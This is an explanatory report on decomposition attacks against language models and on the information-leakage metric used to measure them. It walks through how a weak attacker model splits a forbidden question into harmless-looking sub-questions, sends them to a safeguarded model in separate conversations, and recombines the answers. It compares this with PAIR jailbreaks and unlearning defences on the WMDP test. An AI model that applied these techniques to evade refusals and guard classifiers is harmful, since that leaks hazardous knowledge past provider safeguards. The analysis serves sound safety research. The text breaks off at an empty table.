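# Measuring information leakage in decomposition attacks on language models

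## What is a decomposition attack, and why does judging single answers miss it?

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a task that a language model would refuse into smaller questions that look harmless, asks them separately, and combines the answers outside the model. No single reply has to contain anything objectionable, so a tester who judges the replies one at a time learns little about the danger. Researchers instead try to measure information leakage, which is how much closer the replies together bring the attacker to the forbidden answer.

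### Safeguards and the usual score

Providers rely mainly on two safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model, often on human judgements of good and bad replies, until it declines requests for harmful help. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) called this the primary safeguard at the time in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge. The second is a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it rates unsafe. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) cite an early example, a moderation model that OpenAI trained to recognise 11 undesirable aspects of text.

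Tests of these safeguards usually report an attack success rate, which *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes as the share of attempts in which the model returns an explicitly forbidden output. To decide what counts, testers may check whether the reply opens with a phrase of compliance, or have another model rate the reply and apply a cut-off. This score makes sense when the harm lies in the text itself, as with abuse or slurs, but it fits less well when the attacker wants to find something out.

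### A harmless example

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a capable language model. The company is about to launch an unannounced product in Lisbon, Toronto, Osaka or Nairobi, and the assistant must not reveal which. If someone asks outright, it refuses, and a guard classifier blocks any reply that names the launch city. But staff also use the assistant to plan meetings and trips, so it has to answer questions about venues, dates and flights.

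A curious employee has picked up from office talk that the launch needs a large hall, that it falls in mid-May, and that the executives insist on flying direct. The employee opens three separate conversations:

| Question | Cities that fit the reply |
| --- | --- |
| Where does the company have access to a hall with over 2,000 seats? | Lisbon, Toronto, Osaka |
| Where are the company's usual venues free in mid-May? | Lisbon, Toronto, Nairobi |
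| Which cities have a direct flight from head office? | Lisbon, Osaka, Nairobi |

Each reply leaves three possible cities, and none mentions a launch. Only Lisbon is on all three lists. Someone with no other information would start by giving Lisbon a probability of 0.25. The first reply raises that to about 0.33 and the second to 0.5. The third would raise it to 1 if the office talk were reliable, but with some doubt about that, the probability might be 0.9.

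### The attack in three steps

In the automated version, a language model does the employee's work. The attacker controls a weak model, which is less capable but does whatever the attacker wants. The attacker also has ordinary access to a strong model, which is more capable but has safeguards. Some papers call these models the adversary and the victim. Glukhov and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

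1. The weak model receives the forbidden question and writes a batch of sub-questions, each of which makes sense on its own.
2. The strong model answers each sub-question in a separate conversation, with its input and output filters running. The weak model picks out the relevant part of each reply and adds it to a running record. A blocked reply adds nothing.
3. The weak model reads the whole record and answers the original question.

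The first two steps can repeat up to a fixed budget of queries, with later sub-questions building on earlier answers. An attack need not involve many queries. In the experiments in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, the preprint of Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), an attack typically took six exchanges.

Only the weak model receives the forbidden question, so it doesn't trigger the strong model's refusal training or a classifier that screens the strong model's messages one at a time. At about the same time, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated a closely related attack in which a weak model sends parts of a harmful task to a safe but more capable one.

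### Security and inferential adversaries

Glukhov and colleagues turn the difference between the two ways of scoring into two definitions of an attacker.

A *security adversary* wants a particular kind of output. For an input q there is a set T of forbidden outputs, and the attacker's score for an output a is

s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T, and 0 otherwise.

The model counts as secure only if the score is 0 for every possible input and output. The definition assumes that both sides know T and can check directly whether an output belongs to it. An attack success rate is in effect the average of these 0 and 1 scores.

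An *inferential adversary* wants to answer a question q, but might never put q to the strong model. The set A contains the impermissible answers to q; in a multiple-choice test, its only member is the correct option. The attacker's prior belief is the probability it gives that answer before the exchange, and its posterior belief is the probability it gives the answer after reading the replies. The attacker's score, called the impermissible information leakage, depends on how far the posterior has risen above the prior and on how high the posterior is.

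In the launch example, T contains every reply that names the launch city. The three replies about halls, dates and flights don't name it, so each has a security score of 0 and the attack success rate is 0%. The test shows no problem with the assistant, even though the probability the attacker assigns to Lisbon has risen from 0.25 to 0.9.

The binary score can also count an attack as successful when it leaked nothing. For example, a trick prompt might get the assistant to reply, "Of course! The launch is in Toronto." A tester who looks for a compliant opening would record a success, even if the attacker now knows less than before.

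The provider could stop the leak by adding all three replies to T, but that would also stop everyone else from booking a hall or a flight. No single reply is the obvious one to forbid, because each still leaves three cities open on its own. The leak comes from combining the replies, and a score that evaluates one output at a time can't measure that.

Decomposition attacks differ from jailbreaks in the same way. A jailbreak uses a specially written prompt to make the strong model produce something it would normally refuse to. A multi-turn attack does this gradually, starting with innocent exchanges and escalating within one conversation, so that the model's earlier replies make it more likely to give the forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues point out that both need a forbidden output at the end, or a forbidden combination inside one conversation, which an output filter could catch. A decomposition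 attack needs no such output, and each sub-question starts a fresh conversation, so earlier replies can't influence later ones.

The two adversaries differ in their objectives, though, and their techniques don't always separate cleanly. A jailbreak that extracts a true answer also raises the attacker's belief in that answer, so it can be scored for leakage too. Glukhov and colleagues score a jailbreaking method this way in their experiments, alongside their decomposition attack. The inferential measure is therefore the more general of the two, at least where the harm is that someone knows something.

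### Where the idea comes from

The argument first appeared in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), under the name "mosaic prompts". The paper treats a filter as a function that takes one string, passes it on if it is in a permitted set, and otherwise replaces it with something harmless. Suppose a forbidden text consists of several permitted pieces plus a structure for combining them. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can guarantee only that each piece is permitted, because its input doesn't include the other pieces or the structure. A footnote credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots together poison a human by each performing an act that seems innocent to them.

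They also argue that even a filter that allows only two different replies could fail, since a model might use the two to spell out a forbidden text one bit at a time. Two such replies would be enough to identify the launch city, which is one of four. This is a theoretical worst case. It requires a model that follows the encoding instructions faithfully and a provider that does little to screen what users send.

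The ordinary version also has limits, which Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023. The attacker must already know the structure and which permitted questions to ask. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has in a sense made every forbidden text available, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know the text. In the launch example, the office talk supplies the structure, and without it a list of large halls would be of very little use. So even when a forbidden answer can be broken into harmless parts, an attacker may not gain much from collecting them. The gain has to be measured case by case, against what the attacker knew at the start. The 2023 paper offered definitions and illustrations but no such measurement.

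It also left out what it called "global" methods, which draw on several sources of information at once. A provider that compares a user's conversations has more information than a filter that checks single strings, so the argument from separate conversations is weaker for a user who stays on one account. Glukhov and colleagues expected global methods to remain vulnerable, and their 2024 version adds that an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts or publicly available models.

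Data privacy researchers made a similar discovery decades earlier. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees. The agency passed on medical records for about 135,000 employees and their families, which it believed to be anonymous. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave names along with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes, all three of which were also in the medical records. Six people on the voter list had the same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

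The case is famous, perhaps more than it deserves. Barth-Jones (2012) re-examined the population figures for Cambridge and disputes that it shows how easily such matching works, since Weld's circumstances probably made him identifiable. But the mechanism doesn't depend on Weld. In a smaller example that Sweeney gives from earlier database research, a list of each doctor's patients may be harmless, and so may a list of the drugs each doctor prescribes, but the link between patients and drugs is sensitive because a drug can suggest which disease a patient has. Sweeney notes that access controls don't solve this, because they limit who may receive a piece of data but not what the recipient can work out from it.

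*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) tested what happens when organisations independently release anonymised data about overlapping groups of people. Even a simple combination of the releases breached privacy under a large class of the anonymisation techniques available at the time. Certain methods that add randomness, including differential privacy, provably resisted these attacks. Glukhov and colleagues draw the parallel with AI safety and hope the field will make the same change, from checking whether each release looks safe to limiting what all the releases reveal together.

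### The test set: WMDP

Measuring a change in belief requires questions with known answers and a fixed list of options. Most early measurements use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Every question has four options, so guessing is right 25% of the time, the same starting point as in the launch example. The set had 4,157 questions in the preprint and 3,668 when Li and colleagues published it later in 2024.

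The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote them about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of something dangerous, and removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private check. The two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones, which is some evidence that the public questions track the more dangerous knowledge, at least in biology. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score is less conclusive, since a model may know the separate facts and still be unable to connect them into a plan.

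Few weak models purely guess on this test. In the 2024 paper, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 65.5% of the biosecurity questions and 42.9% of the cybersecurity questions without help. A weak model that answers correctly after an attack might therefore have done so without the strong model, so a fair measurement has to start with the weak model's accuracy on its own.

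## How is impermissible information leakage defined and computed?

The simplest way to measure what an attacker gained is to count correct answers. If a weak model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly on its own and 60 after reading the strong model's replies, the gain is ten percentage points. Glukhov and colleagues found this measure too coarse because it doesn't account for confidence.

Suppose the employee in the launch example initially gives Lisbon, the correct city, a probability of 0.28 and the other three cities 0.24 each. The employee's best guess is already right, so if the assistant's replies raise Lisbon to 0.9, accuracy doesn't change even though the employee is now nearly certain. Conversely, a rise from 0.24 to 0.26 in the correct city's probability may be enough to turn a wrong guess into a right one, which would count as a full success although the employee has learned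 almost nothing.

Impermissible information leakage (IIL) uses the probabilities themselves. The weak model assigns the correct answer probability p0 before it reads the replies (its prior) and p1 afterwards (its posterior).

### Building the formula

A common way to grade a forecast is to take the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. This quantity is the cross-entropy. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain of the truth, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. For the weak model it is −log p0 before the attack and −log p1 afterwards, so the improvement is

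log p1 − log p0 = log(p1/p0).

This log ratio reflects the employee's move from 0.28 to 0.9, which accuracy did not. But it depends only on how many times larger the belief has become. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so with natural logarithms both score 2.20. The attacker probably has the answer after the first rise, but after the second still gives it a probability below 1% and would almost certainly act on a different answer.

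To separate such cases, Glukhov and colleagues multiply the log ratio by the posterior belief:

IIL = p1 × log(p1/p0)

The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 now scores 0.9 × 2.20, or 1.98, and the rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores 0.009 × 2.20, or about 0.02. These scores are in nats because they use natural logarithms.

Subtracting p0 from p1 would also distinguish the two cases, giving 0.8 and 0.008, and is easier to explain, but the logarithm links the measure to information theory. A single answer contributes p1 × log(p1/p0) to mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Glukhov and colleagues use that link when they adapt existing theorems to ask whether a provider can cap leakage.

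### Reading a belief from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Glukhov and colleagues show the weak model a multiple-choice question with four lettered options and instruct it to reply with the letter alone. They treat the probability of each letter as the model's degree of belief in that option.

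The weak model receives only the question for the prior, and the question plus the record of sub-questions and answers for the posterior. The same instructions work in both cases because they tell the model to use any additional information and otherwise to answer from the question alone. The method needs probabilities only from the weak model, which the attacker runs. The strong model only has to return text, so a tester can apply the method to a commercial model whose provider keeps the probabilities private.

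The correct letter's probability can rise without the model having learned anything, because the model may give part of its probability to tokens other than the four letters, such as the first word of a full sentence. Suppose it gives 0.2 to the correct letter, 0.6 to the other three letters together and 0.2 to everything else. If the longer prompt then makes it follow the one-letter format more closely, the correct letter might rise to 0.25. A tester can prevent this by rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1. Glukhov and colleagues don't mention whether they did.

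A belief of 0.9 in this sense also doesn't guarantee that the model is right nine times out of ten. IIL uses beliefs without correcting for miscalibration, so an overconfident weak model will produce more extreme priors and posteriors, and therefore more extreme scores, than a cautious model with the same knowledge.

### Why only the correct answer counts

IIL uses this expression only for the impermissible answer, here the correct option. Mutual information would sum it over all four options and then average the total over the strong model's possible replies.

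Suppose the assistant's replies mislead the employee, who ends up giving Toronto a probability of 0.9 and splitting the other 0.1 equally among the remaining cities. Lisbon's probability falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. The score summed over all four cities is 0.95 nats. It would be the same if Lisbon had received the 0.9, because the sum depends only on how firm the employee's view has become, not on which city it favors. IIL is 1.15 if the employee favors Lisbon, which is a leak from the company's perspective, and −0.07 if the employee favors Toronto, which is not.

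Glukhov and colleagues give the same reason for departing from mutual information. A provider can accept an attacker becoming certain of a permissible answer, which here includes wrong answers. A limit on mutual information would treat that outcome as a failure of the defence.

The general definition allows for several impermissible answers and adds up one term for each. In principle this covers open-ended requests, where the impermissible answers might be all the texts that contain working malicious code, but in practice nobody can list those texts or compute the total probability the weak model assigns to them. For a multiple-choice question with four options and one correct answer, the calculation needs only two numbers.

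### The launch city in numbers

In the original launch example, the employee starts with no preference, and the three replies raise the probability they assign to Lisbon from 0.25 to 0.9. The scores below all compare the current belief with the starting belief.

| Replies read so far | Belief in Lisbon | Log ratio | IIL in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Halls | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
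| Halls and dates | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Halls, dates and flights | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |

If the office talk had been fully reliable, the probability of Lisbon would have risen to 1 and the score would have been ln 4, or 1.39 nats. That is the most that can leak to someone who starts with a probability of 0.25, so the employee extracted about 83% of the maximum.

The score jumps by 0.81 when the flight reply arrives, which is the largest jump because that reply comes last. The order is arbitrary, and each reply rules out one city, so whichever came last would have made the largest jump. A tester therefore can't use these figures to identify a single reply that the provider should have blocked.

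The scores for individual replies also don't add up to the overall IIL. If the tester scored each reply separately, using the belief just before it as the prior, the three scores would be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.53, which total 0.83 instead of 1.15. Log ratios add up, but not once each is multiplied by its posterior. The tester therefore has to calculate IIL once, from the first prior to the last posterior.

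### Gains and losses don't cancel

Some consequences of the formula matter for reading averages, although Glukhov and colleagues don't discuss them. They follow from simple algebra.

The largest possible gain on a question is ln(1/p0), reached when the posterior p1 is 1. This has no upper limit, because p0 can be arbitrarily close to 0. The derivative of p1 × ln(p1/p0) with respect to p1 is ln(p1/p0) + 1, which is zero when p1 = p0/e, so the minimum score is −p0/e. Since p0 is at most 1, the loss on a question can't exceed 1/e, or about 0.37 nats.

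As the belief falls below p0/e, the score starts to rise again. An employee whose belief in Lisbon falls from 0.25 to 0.09 scores −0.09, while one whose belief falls to 0.01 scores −0.03. If the replies reduce the belief to 0, the score is 0, the same as if the conversation had never taken place.

Suppose a test has two questions. On one, the probability the weak model gives the correct answer rises from 0.05 to 0.9, which scores +2.60. On the other, it falls from 0.9 to 0.05, which scores −0.14. The model gets one question right both before and after. The mean log ratio and the mean change in belief are both 0, but the mean IIL is +1.23.

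Whether this is a defect depends on what the average is for. A provider might argue that the two questions shouldn't cancel, because an attacker who has learned a dangerous fact is still a threat even if they are now confused about a different one. But the attacker doesn't have the answer key and can't tell which of the two beliefs improved, so an attacker who acts on both is no more reliable than before. For a task that needs many correct answers in a row, the second view seems closer to the truth, and an average of +1.23 would overstate the danger.

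The same asymmetry can make noise look like leakage. Suppose the strong model's replies are irrelevant, but the longer prompt shifts the weak model's belief from 0.25 up to 0.40 on half the questions and down to 0.10 on the other half. The average belief is still 0.25, but the two scores are +0.19 and −0.09, so the mean IIL is about +0.05. The effect is small here, but any scatter around an unchanged average pushes the mean above 0, and adding more questions won't remove it.

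Glukhov and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the attack. This doesn't reveal the problem either, because it leaves out questions that went from right to wrong. In the two-question test, it would be 100%. The change in accuracy would have shown no overall gain, so it is worth reporting alongside IIL even though it is coarse. Reporting gains and losses separately would also help.

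### Weak models that start out confidently wrong

Because gains have no upper limit, the highest scores go to weak models that initially assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. A model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9 scores 4.05 nats, while one that rises from 0.25 to 0.9 scores 1.15. Both end at the same probability, and an attacker could do the same things with either.

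The higher score is fair in one sense, because the replies had to overcome the first model's confidence in a wrong answer as well as supply the right one. It is harder to defend as a measure of danger. This way of scoring also lets a few questions dominate an average. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4 on nine questions and from 0.01 to 0.9 on a tenth, the mean score is 0.57, and the tenth question contributes about 70% of it.

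This happens in practice. In one case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the weak model assigned 84% probability to a wrong option and 10% to the correct one before the attack, and 98.5% to the correct one afterwards. The measured leakage is 2.25 nats. If the model had started with equal probabilities for all options and ended at the same 98.5%, the leakage would have been 1.35 nats, so the other 0.9 nats come from the weak model's initial mistake.

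To remove outliers and reflect realistic use, Glukhov and colleagues attacked only questions on which the weak model's initial entropy was above 0.25. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the answer options, and it is 0 when the model is certain. They say this threshold excludes questions where the model gives any one option a probability above about 0.97.

But the filter only limits confidence in any single option and sets no minimum for p0. A model that splits nearly all of its probability between two wrong options, and gives the correct one 0.005, has more than enough entropy to pass. If its probability for the correct option then rises to 0.9, it scores 4.67. The filter also drops questions on which the model was already confident in the correct answer, where almost nothing could have leaked. A model that starts at 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 nats. Averages from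 these experiments therefore describe questions on which the attacker was unsure, and they would probably be lower over the whole test.

### Which logarithm?

All the scores so far use natural logarithms. Using base 2 would give scores in bits, which are 1.44 times as large. The launch example would score 1.66 bits out of a maximum of 2.

Glukhov and colleagues write "log" in the definition without specifying the base, so the unit of leakage is unclear. The unit affects how a published average compares with the maximum possible leakage. For an attacker who starts at a probability of 0.25, a score of 0.5 is 36% of the maximum if the unit is nats and 25% if it is bits.

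Two clues suggest which logarithm base the paper uses, but neither is conclusive. First, *A False Sense of Safety* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, uses base 2 for entropy in a background section but a plain "log" for leakage. Second, the published description of the entropy filter fits base 2. With four options, an entropy above 0.25 implies that the most likely option has a probability below about 0.97 in base 2, or below about 0.95 with natural logarithms. However, an appendix to *A False Sense of Safety* gives the same 0.97 for a threshold of 0.5, which fits neither base. Even if the filter did use base 2, the leakage scores might not. The base doesn't affect which of two attacks scores higher, so comparisons within the paper are safe, but comparisons with scores calculated elsewhere are less safe.

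### The weak model's part in the score

A low score may mean that the strong model revealed little or that the weak model's sub-questions were bad. Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack in which the weak model had to predict what a program would print. Its sub-questions referred to parts of the program but didn't include the code, and the strong model responded that no code had been provided. The attack failed because of this omission, not because of the strong model's safeguards.

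Other parts of the set-up can also lose information. The attacker was limited to six sub-questions, in two rounds of three. The weak model cut each reply down to the part it selected as relevant, and may have cut too much. It then had to answer the final question with a letter immediately, without first writing out any reasoning about the record. A person with time to study the same replies might have learned more from them.

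IIL measures what one particular attacker extracted, and a more skilful attacker might extract more from the same strong model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) has the same limit. It sets up a game in which an adversary tries to infer a yes-or-no fact about a secret from a model's harmless replies. Because the adversary sees only the text that an ordinary user would see, the paper presents its measurements as a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internals could extract.

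A better attacker doesn't always have a higher IIL. If two weak models both finish at 0.9, one that started at 0.05 scores 2.60 and one that started at 0.5 scores 0.53. The second is just as dangerous at the end, but its score is about a fifth as large because it started higher. IIL rises with a weak model's skill at asking and combining questions, but falls with its prior knowledge of the subject. Glukhov and colleagues compared three weak models and acknowledge that differences in their abilities and starting beliefs make them hard to rank. Comparing strong models while keeping the weak model and the questions fixed would be safer.

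IIL isn't a reliable lower bound on the strong model's contribution either, because noise can raise it and the weak model may have produced some of the gain by itself.

### Letting the weak model answer its own questions

In theory, an attacker can't increase the expected leakage about the answer by reworking the record of replies. Glukhov and colleagues prove this for their measure as a version of the data processing inequality from information theory.

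The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs already reflect all the information it has, which isn't true of language models. A model may have all the facts it needs and still pick the wrong letter when it has to answer immediately, but get the question right if it writes the facts down first. The weak model in a decomposition attack does write things down, so writing alone, without the strong model's help, might account for some of the rise from p0 to p1.

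Running the attack with the weak model in both roles shows how much belief rises without the strong model. The weak model writes the sub-questions, answers them from its own knowledge and combines the answers as usual.

In the launch example, the employee might write down the same three questions and answer them from memory, without the assistant. Suppose this raises the probability of Lisbon from 0.25 to 0.6, which scores 0.53 nats, while using the assistant raises it to 0.9, which scores 1.15. Subtracting the first score from the second puts the assistant's contribution at 0.63 (0.62 if the rounded scores are used). Alternatively, a tester could use 0.6 as the prior, since the employee could get that far alone. The assistant's contribution is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.36. By either method, the assistant leaked much less than 1.15 nats. The two results differ because IIL doesn't add up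 across steps, so anyone who runs the control has to state which method they used.

Glukhov and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 2 July 2024 and a revised one on 30 October. The first version, *A False Sense of Safety*, includes a self-answer control. The weak model was Mistral-7B-Instruct and the strong model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, both long out of date. The team took the first 30 questions on illegal activities from each of three public sets. Annotators from the team read the weak model's final answers instead of calculating IIL, and marked each as empty, containing a refusal, irrelevant, or addressing the question with relevant information. The table gives the number of answers in the last category, which the paper calls "affirmative".

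| Question set (30 each) | Mistral asked directly | Mistral answers its own sub-questions | Llama 2 answers the sub-questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden Questions | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful Behaviours | 19 | 27 | 23 |
| DangerousQA | 8 | 26 | 27 |
| Total (of 90) | 47 | 83 | 80 |

Breaking up the questions raised Mistral's affirmative answers from 47 to 83 when it worked alone. Mistral with the strong model, Llama 2, reached 80, so Llama 2 added nothing on this count. A tester who compared only the first and last columns would have wrongly credited Llama 2 with 33 extra answers.

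The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The annotators judged whether an answer was relevant but not whether it was correct, so Llama 2 could have made the answers more accurate without changing the totals. The first set also left little room for improvement, since both versions of the attack reached 30 out of 30. The team acknowledges that its own annotators might be biased, and it meant the exercise only to show that an automated attack was feasible.

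Glukhov and colleagues concluded that the weak model has knowledge that a direct question doesn't bring out. They also saw it add information to its summaries that wasn't in any of the replies it had received. In their view, this could make it difficult to separate the risk that a deployed model adds from the effect of a capable attacker.

The published version of the paper, which reports the IIL results, has no such control. Glukhov and colleagues subtract only the weak model's belief when it answers immediately, so the measured leakage includes anything the model could have gained by answering its own sub-questions. It is unclear how large that gain is on a multiple-choice test. It could be smaller than in the 2024 experiment, because writing out sub-questions won't help a model that lacks the fact it needs. But the question is harder to dismiss because the attack remained effective even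 when the team replaced the strong model with a version trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Perhaps that version still leaked that knowledge, or perhaps part of the gain never depended on the strong model's knowledge. A self-answer control would help to distinguish these explanations.

A later measure has the same gap. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) defines misuse uplift as the rate of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help minus the weak model's rate when prompted directly. This baseline doesn't include what the weak model could do by answering its own sub-questions.

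## What does the measure show on WMDP?

Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage on WMDP twice, with different questions, models and settings. Their October 2024 preprint gives its averages as numbers, but it covers few questions and only one strong model. The version they presented in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, covers many more questions and models, but it shows its main results only in charts. The preprint is therefore more useful for estimating how much leaked, while the published version is more useful for judging how widely the result holds.

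| | October 2024 preprint | ICLR 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 35 biology, 64 chemistry | 126 biology, 283 chemistry, 335 cybersecurity |
| Strong models | 1 | 4 |
| Weak models | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy below which a question was dropped | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Main results | Numbers | Charts |

Every model in both rounds dates from 2024, so the scores are a record of what this attack got out of that generation.

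### The preprint's numbers

To find questions that a provider might plausibly block, the team ran Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, over the biology and chemistry questions and kept those it rated unsafe. An input filter using the same classifier would block any of these questions if someone asked it directly. The team then dropped the questions on which the weak model was already nearly certain of an answer and ran the attack five times on each of the rest. The strong model was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on its inputs and outputs.

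For comparison, the team used PAIR, an automated jailbreak. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt meant to make the strong model answer the forbidden question itself, a judge model scores the reply, and the attacking model revises the prompt. A PAIR attack normally counts as successful when the judge's score is high enough. To measure leakage instead, the team gave the replies to the weak model and had it answer the multiple-choice question, as it does at the end of a decomposition attack. The table shows the mean impermissible information leakage (IIL) for each method.

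| Weak model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 |

Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.4. Three of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was chemistry with Mistral-7B, where the gap between 0.48 and 0.32 had p = 0.317, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good. The methods may still differ there, because the comparison used at most 64 questions, too few to establish a difference of that size.

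Mistral-7B also scored higher than Llama-8B on both subjects. Llama-8B has safety training and the team describes Mistral-7B as having none, so Llama-8B may have helped less with the attack. But Mistral-7B may have started with lower beliefs in the correct answers, which would also raise its scores.

### How large is a leakage of 0.95?

If the weak model starts at 0.25, a score of 0.95 in natural logarithms means it ends at about 0.81. By the same conversion, the lowest decomposition score in the table, 0.38, corresponds to a rise to 0.52, and the lowest PAIR score, 0.16, to a rise to 0.38. These are large changes for an attacker who sends six questions. If the scores are in bits, 0.95 corresponds to a smaller rise, to about 0.67.

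However, 0.95 is an average, and very different results could produce it. The mean would also be 0.95 if the strong model's replies made no difference on three quarters of the questions and raised the weak model's belief from 0.02 to 0.98 on the rest. The attacker would then have learned the answer to one question in four, whereas in the earlier case it has a good idea of the answer to nearly every question.

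The ± 0.22 gives a hint about which is closer to the truth. If the weak model had started every question at 0.25, all scores would lie between −0.09 and 1.39. With 35 questions and a mean of 0.95, the standard error could then be at most about 0.12, even if every score were at one end of that range or the other. So if the ± 0.22 is a standard error, Mistral-7B must have started well below 0.25 on some questions, unless the entropy filter left only about ten questions. In that case, part of the 0.95 comes from questions on which the model initially favoured a wrong answer. If the scores are in bits, the limit would be about 0.18, which is still below 0.22 but makes the argument weaker.

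Llama-8B's biology score of 0.59 ± 0.09 needs no such explanation, and it may better reflect how much a typical biology question leaked.

### More questions and more models

For the published version, Glukhov and colleagues added cybersecurity questions and a second guard classifier, Google's ShieldGemma, and kept any question that either classifier rated unsafe. This raised the number of chemistry questions from 64 to 283, so the choice of classifier heavily affects which questions count as impermissible. The two classifiers flagged about 69% of WMDP's chemistry questions, 17% of its cybersecurity questions and 10% of its biology questions, based on the subject totals in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test. The strong model itself might not have refused every flagged question.

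The four strong models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and two modified Llama models, one with extra refusal training (DeRTa) and one trained to forget hazardous knowledge. The weak models were Mistral-7B, Llama-8B and the somewhat larger Mistral Nemo. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma screened both questions and replies, and a third classifier, Prompt Guard, screened the questions for jailbreaks. If any classifier flagged a question or reply, the weak model received nothing for that query.

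The team also switched from having the models choose each token partly at random, as in the preprint, to having them always choose the most probable one in the published version. They did this because earlier research had found that a lot of randomness can weaken a model's safety training. In this respect, the published version is the harder test for an attacker.

Both methods still extracted information, and decomposition again extracted more on average than PAIR, including from the two modified Llama models. It also triggered the filters less often on average and took less time, partly because it often needed fewer than the six queries allowed.

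Decomposition also had a higher success rate than PAIR, measured as the share of initially wrong answers that were right after the attack. So the weak models changed some of their answers rather than only becoming more confident in them.

The success rate needs a baseline, though, because a weak model that guessed again at random among the four options, regardless of its first answer, would have a 25% success rate with no leakage. The comparison with PAIR is therefore more informative than either success rate alone.

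### Was PAIR a fair comparison?

PAIR may have been at a disadvantage. Its designers presented it as a way to jailbreak models in twenty queries, and here it had six. In the adaptation that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the weak model also judged the replies and recorded one only if it scored higher than the best so far. A useful reply that scored lower would have been lost, whereas the decomposition attack kept an extract from every reply that got past the filters. A different jailbreak, or PAIR with a larger query budget, might have done better.

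On the biology question where decomposition raised the weak model's belief in the correct answer from 10% to 98.5%, PAIR raised it to 80%. PAIR leaked 1.66 nats, compared with 2.25 for decomposition. The filters blocked PAIR's first prompt but not its second, which presented the request as beneficial research. The strong model's reply was also harmless enough to pass the filters, and the weak model worked out the answer from it.

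So the jailbreak leaked information much as a decomposition attack does, without producing a reply that the filters flagged as forbidden. The example also suggests that the difference in the averages depends more on how efficiently each method collects useful facts than on whether it breaks the strong model's rules.

### Why did biology leak more?

In the published version, decomposition performed differently across the three subjects, with biology standing out. The team tried to explain this by difficulty, which it approximated by the weak model's initial entropy. Across all the data, questions with higher initial entropy leaked less. A straight line fitted to this relationship predicted the average leakage of two subjects to within 0.04, but missed biology by 0.1. (The paper names biology in both groups, apparently by mistake for cybersecurity.)

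The direction of this relationship is surprising. If a weak model's beliefs were well calibrated and the attack always left it certain of the truth, its expected leakage would equal its initial entropy, so leakage should rise with uncertainty. The opposite result could mean that questions the weak model found difficult were also difficult to split up or to answer from the replies. It could also mean that the weak models were overconfident, so that on some low-entropy questions they were fairly sure of a wrong answer and had a lot to learn. In that case, the result would be partly a product of the formula.

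Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the strong model's own accuracy may also matter. Llama 3.1 70B answered 81.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7% in chemistry and 56.2% in cybersecurity, so it had the most correct information to leak in biology.

### A strong model trained to forget

The test most directly relevant to defences used a model that had undergone *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a successful jailbreak can still extract it. Their method, now usually called RMU, fine-tunes a model to shift its internal activations away from their normal pattern on hazardous text while keeping them roughly unchanged on ordinary text.

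In their own tests, the method cut the biology score of Yi-34B, an open model, from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above chance. A simple classifier trained on the modified model's activations recovered little of the lost knowledge. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the modified model after 2,500, but this test used only one prompt from each of two subjects.

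Glukhov and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 70B and then attacked the result. The table below includes MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | After unlearning |
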